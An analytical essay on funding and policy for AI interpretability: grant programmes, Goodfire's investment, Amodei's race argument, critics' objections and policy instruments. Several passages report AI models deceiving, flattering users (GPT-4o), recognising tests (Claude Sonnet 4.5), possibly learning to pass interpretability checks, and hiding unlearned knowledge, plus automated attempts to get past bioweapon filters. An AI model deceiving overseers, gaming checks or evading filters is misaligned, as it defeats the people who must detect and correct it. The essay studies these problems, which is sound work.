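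Schmidt Sciences' most important condition is that a new method should outperform methods that don't use the model's weights. In AuditBench, black-box tools were often better than white-box ones at finding planted faults, so researchers need to show that a white-box detector benefits from its extra access. Schmidt Sciences also excludes work on better sparse autoencoders unless it tests whether they help to monitor or steer a model. These terms would have discouraged much of the research on reconstruction accuracy that later disappointed Google DeepMind's team.

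Schmidt Sciences defines deception as a model's words or actions conflicting with what it "internally represents to be true". Researchers must therefore establish what the model represented as well as what it said, and establishing what it represented is an unsolved interpretability problem. A probe trained on true and false sentences might learn to detect common statements instead of statements the model represents as true. Schmidt Sciences acknowledges in its call that no universal detector exists and describes probes as the best current method.

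Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition intended to strengthen the evidence. Red teams will set the problems, and blue teams will have to discover deceptive behaviour without being told what it is. The contest tests the main promise of white-box tools, that they can reveal faults nobody thought to look for. However, the red teams will have chosen the faults, and a real model may deceive in ways they did not imagine.

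The call describes the programme as a pilot that might lead to a "significantly larger investment" if it succeeds. This lets the funder stop early, but it also gives researchers a reason to emphasise successes. The call partly corrects for this by inviting negative results, including cases where ordinary training consistently outperforms steering based on interpretability.

### Private investors and laboratories

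The largest single sum came from investors, who put $150 million into the interpretability company Goodfire in February 2026, less than a year after its previous round, SVDaily reported. The investors, who included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, valued the company at $1.25 billion. The $150 million would pay for 100 AI Forge projects at the funding cap from AI Forge's first round.

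Goodfire wants to build a "model design environment" where developers could find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and retrain only those parts. It also works with medical and biological researchers to extract knowledge from scientific models. In a funding announcement, the company claims that its methods halved the rate of false statements in one language model and revealed a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The announcement doesn't include the figures needed to check either claim.

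Goodfire's funding shows that investors will support some interpretability work, so DARPA's argument that companies neglect the problems in AI Forge because solving them brings no immediate profit does not apply to the whole field. Investors will pay for tools that make a model more accurate or lead to a medical discovery, but they have less reason to pay someone to search for a dangerous mechanism in another company's model, especially if the search would probably find nothing. Public and philanthropic money is more useful for that kind of work.

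The leading laboratories pay for their own interpretability teams. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens, and OpenAI's trained the sparse transformers. These teams can study the newest models during training, and a university grant doesn't guarantee that access. Their salaries and computing are probably a large part of the field's costs, so any estimate of total spending depends heavily on guesses about the laboratories' internal budgets.

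### Tools or readable systems?

The sums differ in what they pay for as well as in size:

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge, first round | up to $1.5 million per project | 1 year | examining existing systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $0.3–1 million per project | 1–3 years | examining and steering existing models |
| Goodfire's investors | $150 million | not stated | examining and retraining networks |
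| US Department of Defense, SOLIR | $7.5 million | 5 years | combining learning with readable rules |

SOLIR, a project led by Rutgers University, aims to develop the mathematics for systems that learn from data and also reason with explicit knowledge (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). The University of Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million of the project's funding to study how a system can choose the concepts and rules it needs and compress them without losing important information. The team will release software and test it on examples such as emergency response.

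DARPA launched a related programme, CLARA, in February 2026. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, explains that companies usually attach a reasoning program to a finished language model, and that DARPA thinks this provides only weak guarantees. CLARA is meant to integrate the two from the start, so that logical proofs can support the system's conclusions. A proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the conclusion may still be wrong if a neural network supplied a false premise.

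Goodfire's product belongs with the tools, even though the company describes its work as designing models, because a developer who retrains one part of a neural network still has a network that needs interpretation. SOLIR and CLARA are closer to the neuro-symbolic models that Yang proposed, but neither has yet shown that this approach can produce a general language model.

The difference in funding partly reflects what organisations already use. A tool that works on existing models could help thousands of companies, while a readable language model must first become good enough for them to adopt. For tabular data, readable models already perform well and cost little to train, so a bank that wants to try one may need staff time more than a research grant.

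Training costs explain why grants have done less for readable language models. The main run for Steerling-8B took about three weeks on 320 chips, or roughly 161,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $400,000. Training a second version without the concept bottleneck, to measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance, would bring the total to about $800,000 before salaries. That would use up most of even the largest Schmidt Sciences grant.

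Ordinary models of similar size used 2 to 16 times as much computing as Steerling-8B, which would cost $800,000 to $6.4 million at the same price. A developer therefore needs several million dollars to match the best-trained small models, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones, so training one on Steerling-8B's scale would cost an estimated $40 million to $400 million, the upper figure being well over twice what Goodfire raised.

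### What outsiders can study

Money alone doesn't give researchers access to the models they want to study. According to the NSF announcement of AI Forge, companies have the powerful models and computing, while universities have the people and the time for basic research. The programme is meant to give universities access to "frontier-scale compute and models".

That promise may not include weights. GovSignals says the first round will provide access through the cloud, and tells applicants to estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Credits for a commercial model usually pay for sending it prompts and receiving its answers. That would be enough for the second challenge, tracing failures from outside, but not for the first, which requires researchers to examine and alter a model's internal mechanisms.

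Researchers without access to private weights can still probe, patch and steer open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and plant faults in them to test whether a tool works. The AuditBench comparison did not require private weights. Researchers can also test private models from outside, for instance by submitting pairs of mortgage applications that differ only in the address.

Outside researchers cannot confirm that a private model works in the same way as an open one. They could not examine GPT-6 Astra's activations to find out why its written reasoning became less informative. If new models run some of their layers repeatedly or reason without words, tools developed on ordinary open-weight models may fail in ways that only the companies can see. METR's investigation of Anthropic's security incidents shows that a company can let outsiders in, but Anthropic had to agree to the investigation's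 terms.

AI Forge has other restrictions on who can take part. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, and foreign researchers need individual approval. Each university may submit only one proposal per round. But researchers should normally release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so people outside the programme can use the tools. A foreign regulator could use them on an open-weight model immediately, but would need the company's cooperation to use a white-box tool on a private model.

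## Should inspectable systems be promoted?

Governments can promote inspectable AI by funding research, giving outsiders access to models, favouring readable systems in public purchasing, making companies disclose how they inspected a model, or requiring models to be readable. Present evidence justifies funding research and giving outsiders access, but not requiring all models to be readable. The case for requiring readability depends heavily on how a model is used. A bank can adopt a readable credit-scoring model today, but nobody can yet build a readable language model that competes with the best ordinary ones.

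### The case for promotion

Ordinary testing can miss faults, as it did with the pneumonia model's asthma rule and Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that nobody can rely on a model's own account of whether it deceives people. He compares asking a model about this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but a deceptive model would lie.

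Inspectability also matters to the people a system affects. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know the real reason to challenge the decision properly, and the bank needs to be able to find that reason to correct it. Amodei claims that opacity is a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessment because the law requires explainable decisions. That overstates the law in Europe and America, where lenders must give accurate reasons but may use an opaque model if it can supply them.

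*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo to American policymakers, argues that understanding AI systems would help them spread. It cites a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt systems that behave unpredictably and Congress will not fund them. On this view, a government that wants more AI in hospitals and the armed forces has as much reason to fund interpretability as one that wants less.

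The memo also recommends public money because the government's research plan prioritizes work that industry neglects for lack of quick returns. Interpretability only partly fits that description. Goodfire already works with partners such as the Mayo Clinic, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage by applying interpretability in industries that value explanations. Companies are more likely to neglect findings that mainly benefit others. A developer who discovers a dangerous mechanism bears the cost of any delay, though most of the benefit goes to the public, and no company profits much from publishing a negative result or a test that its competitors can use.

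### Amodei's race

Amodei's main argument is that people must speed up interpretability so that it matures before AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" exist. In 2025 he thought that could happen as soon as 2026 or 2027. Such systems would act with great autonomy and be central to the economy and national security, so he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

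This would be hard even on his own timeline. He was willing to bet that within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would work like an MRI scan that reliably diagnoses problems in very advanced models. The earliest of those dates is three years after 2027. He hoped that restrictions on selling chips to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but even two full years would not close the three-year gap.

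However, the argument doesn't require a finished scanner, because Amodei thinks each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. He also thinks interpretability is the most likely source of convincing evidence that a model is dangerous. But the argument assumes that more money and researchers would bring understanding sooner. If people cannot understand how large networks generalise, extra funding will not help, and only slower development or other safeguards could reduce the danger.

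Amodei also announced a nearer goal for Anthropic, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, did not include this one. The company had also just retired the current form of its alignment goal on that list, saying it needed to reflect on which goals are most effective. It reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, which shows how often Anthropic uses the methods but not what share of problems they detect. In December, Lindsey confirmed that the company's interpretability team had moved from pursuing full understanding towards more immediate safety work.

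Published results fall well short of the goal. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped the investigator only slightly with the easiest models and hindered it with some harder ones. Anthropic's researchers may do better with better tools. The company could show this by letting outsiders plant faults in a model and then publishing the share its team found.

If understanding of AI systems comes late, the alternative is to slow their development, which Amodei thought barely possible in 2025. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei called this delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only months apart, but it is far shorter than a gap of three years or more.

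### Accuracy before explanation

A patient with a tumour wants the program most likely to find it, even if no one can explain how the program works. Suppose an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 tumours and an inspectable one finds 88. A hospital that insists on the inspectable program would miss seven more of every 100. Medicine has long accepted treatments that no one could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, because experience had shown that it worked.

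Rudin replies that, for data in tables, hospitals and banks seldom have to give up so much accuracy, because readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. For images they do, so a different reply is needed. A trial shows only that a program works on the patients and scanners in the trial. If the program has learned to rely on a mark that one hospital prints on scans of its sickest patients, it may fail at the next hospital. Results from aspirin trials are safer to generalise because human bodies differ less between hospitals than scanners and record-keeping do.

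This reply justifies asking developers to look for such shortcuts before a hospital uses the program, and to test it at several hospitals. It doesn't justify missing the seven tumours to get a readable design, or showing every doctor a highlighted scan. When clinicians became less accurate because they used a biased model, highlighting the regions that decided its output recovered little of the lost accuracy.

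### People cannot explain themselves either

Human decisions are often opaque too. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of drivers, who usually cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next. A loan officer may likewise refuse an applicant on instinct and think of a respectable reason afterwards. It seems unfair to demand more of a machine, especially if it makes fewer mistakes.

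The comparison with human decision-makers is a good objection to demanding a complete account of a network's computation, since no loan officer could give one of her own brain. But it doesn't justify refusing to give any reasons. American lenders must already tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, whether a person or software made the decision, so applying that rule to software creates no double standard.

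A faulty model can also harm more people than a prejudiced official. Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers who each assess 50 applications a year, and one of them marks down applicants from poor areas. Her prejudice affects at most 50 applicants a year. If a single model with the same fault replaces all the officers, it affects up to 10,000 a year, and none of them can get a different opinion from another officer. A network is also easier to examine than a person, because an investigator can rerun a decision with only one fact changed. Where a stricter check costs little and protects thousands of people, there is good reason to require it.

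### Can a short explanation describe a complex system?

Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by its neurons and circuits. They argue that a network is a complex system whose behaviour arises from countless weak connections, and compare it to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule.

They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would be too short to describe a leading model adequately. The model's weights take up terabytes, whereas the explanation would be perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times shorter. If such a short description were enough, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where the dangers often are.

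Their second complaint is the field's poor record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, did one task, but the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. AI Frontiers calls the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommends spending less on such work and planning as if it will fail.

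The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the same objections without naming the essay. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists study much less convenient systems and have not given up, so he argues that AI researchers should be as ambitious. His argument is encouraging but not decisive, because a system can be deterministic and still have no short description, and biologists don't claim to predict a person's behavior from their neurons.

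Potts has better evidence against the claim that interpretability research has had no returns. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find what was then a leading image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, circuits that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to improvements in a rival type of network.

Potts concedes that he had no such success to report in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of its training and its standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody traced the flattery to a circuit. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5, done after Potts wrote, is closer to the success he wanted.

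That experiment also supports part of the critics' case. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining each part. The direction researchers used to weaken Sonnet 4.5's test awareness was such a pattern. The critics therefore agree that people should look inside models, but they object to trying to explain them part by part.

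The argument about length is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. A forecaster can correctly attribute tomorrow's rain to a cold front without summarising the atmosphere, and an auditor can find that a bank's network relied on an address without summarising the network. But proving that a model has no dangerous mechanism requires knowledge of the unusual cases, so the argument still holds there.

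Goodfire's evidence that most neurons have one main function makes the project look less hopeless than it did in 2025, although the company's claims drew excessive praise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work important but said it does not mean interpretability will soon be solved. Hyperdimensional was hopeful about the finding but described the field as "very far from being solved". It cited a warning from Chris Olah, who pioneered the field, that much of what happens in networks may be impossible to observe.

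### False assurance

An explanation can lead people to trust a system they ought to doubt. In experiments, people accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with reasons. A company could similarly present a few readable features as proof that its model is safe. If a regulator believed the company and relaxed other checks, inspection would have made things worse.

But ordinary tests can give false assurance too. Shone and Dunlap examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. The training had lowered the models' scores on cybersecurity questions, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The scores alone would therefore have made those models look safer than they were. Studying the models' neurons helped to show how the knowledge was hidden.

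Amodei suggests treating interpretability like a secret exam. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what their tools find, because it might learn to pass the tools' checks without becoming harmless. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, because each time they change the training in response to a result, a little information about the exam leaks into the training.

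This precaution would keep the evidence independent, but regulators would still need to know how often the tools are wrong. They could ask how many planted faults a tool found, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Without those figures, a tool's explanation should not replace any other safeguard.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Testing often gives quicker results than interpretability. The most successful tools in AuditBench were black-box. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways past the filters it uses to block requests about biological weapons, then had an automated system attempt the same eight questions against three versions of the filters. The company reports that the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other, in one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic judged its own system, but the result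 suggests that testing can still improve quickly.

Success rates alone cannot show whether extra money would do more good in testing or in inspection, because the two methods may find the same faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which testing finds 60 and inspection finds 40. Inspection adds only five faults to the total if testing also finds 35 of those 40, but it adds 20 if testing finds 20 of them. If the same money could instead raise testing's total to 70, a funder should prefer testing in the first case and inspection in the second. Averages such as AuditBench's don't show this overlap, so studies that compare the two methods should also report which faults only one of them found.

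If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on a massive amount of testing by people and AI systems trying to expose the model's weaknesses. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. Models have become better at recognising tests since he wrote, which makes that investment more urgent.

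### Insight can make models more powerful

Potts's examples of useful interpretability research also show that it can speed up AI development. Orgad and colleagues report that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. They note that some researchers consider such improvements dangerous, because the same knowledge makes models both safer and more capable. If Amodei is right that interpretability is in a race with AI capability, a discovery that helps capability more than inspection could leave inspectors further behind.

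So far the effect is probably small. Potts acknowledges that interpretability doesn't seem prominent in AI's main advances, although he thinks this impression undervalues informal analysis. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve their models with or without public grants. A funder can reduce the risk by choosing projects that detect deception or hidden faults rather than projects that design better networks.

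### Five policy instruments

These arguments support different policies for different uses:

| Instrument | Credit score | Medical image reader | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | low priority | yes | yes |
| Access for outside researchers | yes | yes | yes |
| Preference in public purchasing | yes | only between equally accurate systems | not yet |
| Disclosure of how the model was inspected | yes | yes | yes |
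| Legal requirement of readability | only if lenders can justify exceptions | no | no |

**Research grants.** In its memo, the Federation asks the US government to name interpretability a strategic priority in its national research plan, so that agencies adjust their budgets to match. It proposes ordinary grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a set standard if someone develops it. Ordinary grants are the easiest to defend because experts can judge each proposal separately. Tax credits and purchase commitments need a precise definition of interpretability, or companies could claim money for routine debugging.

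The memo suggests that interpretability might help developers correct a model's outdated facts, remove secrets it has memorised or block the prompts that defeat its safeguards, all without damaging its other abilities. These are still hopes, but a funder can test them. For example, researchers could remove a secret, try hard to recover it and check whether the model still does everything else as well as before. Grants for credit scoring matter less, since banks can already train accurate, readable models cheaply.

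**Access for outside researchers.** Grants alone won't let universities look inside the most powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists recommends agreements under which government agencies look for security weaknesses in AI systems and interpretability researchers help repair them. According to Mathur, Amodei now wants a law that also gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on who should pay these evaluators, what they need to see and how to protect their independence.

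Giving evaluators access inside companies is worthwhile even if interpretability progresses slowly, because they can also run better black-box tests, read training records and question engineers. The main risk is theft of the weights, which a company can reduce by having evaluators work on its own secure computers. For systems that score credit or read medical images, the regulator or an appointed auditor needs the access. Applicants and patients would gain little from a copy of the weights.

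**Preference in public purchasing.** The memo recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes uses, by counting a poor understanding of how a system works as a cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency adds $1.5 million to the opaque bid for the risk of hidden faults, the more interpretable system becomes the cheaper bid.

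Choosing the $1.5 million is difficult because the proposal requires a ranking of companies' interpretability efforts, which the memo describes as "currently challenging" to define. Without a ranking, an agency could choose a language model with an attractive display of concepts over one that is easier to investigate. An agency can make the comparison for a scoring system, because its staff can read a rule list and check whether it predicts as well as the opaque alternative. For systems that read medical images, preferring the inspectable one makes sense only when both are equally accurate on the agency's own patients. When it buys a language model, an agency could instead demand specific rights in the contract, such as the right to keep full records and to have an auditor examine the model after an incident.

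**Disclosure.** In his 2025 essay, Amodei favoured requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argued that companies could learn from one another and that the public would see which were more responsible. Such a requirement costs little and doesn't commit anyone to one method. But as Brittney Ball notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei later admitted that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is one of his reasons for wanting evaluators inside companies.

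A rule could leave companies less choice by listing what they must report. For a language model, they could report which interpretability tools they used, how the tools performed on planted faults, what behaviour they failed to explain, and whether they trained the model on the tools' findings. The maker of a system that reads medical images could report which shortcuts it looked for and how accuracy varied between hospitals. A bank could report the accuracy of the best readable model it tried, as Rudin proposed.

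**A legal requirement of readability.** In 2025, Amodei opposed making companies run interpretability tests because it was "not even clear" what a law should require. He has since become much more open to regulation. The framework Mathur describes includes compulsory risk assessments and independent tests, and would let regulators block a model's release or even its training. Its five principles do not include readability.

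A requirement to use readable models is easiest to defend for credit scoring. Legislators could require lenders to use them unless a lender shows that an opaque model is clearly more accurate. An absolute ban on opaque models would be harder to justify, since the newest ones may better predict which borrowers will default. Auditors would still have to check readable models for discrimination.

For programs that read medical images, the same law could deprive patients of the most accurate ones in exchange for explanations that have done little to help doctors. For frontier language models, it would amount to a ban, because no developer could comply. Some people want such a ban because of the dangers of powerful AI, but a legislature that agrees with them should pass one openly rather than present it as a readability standard.
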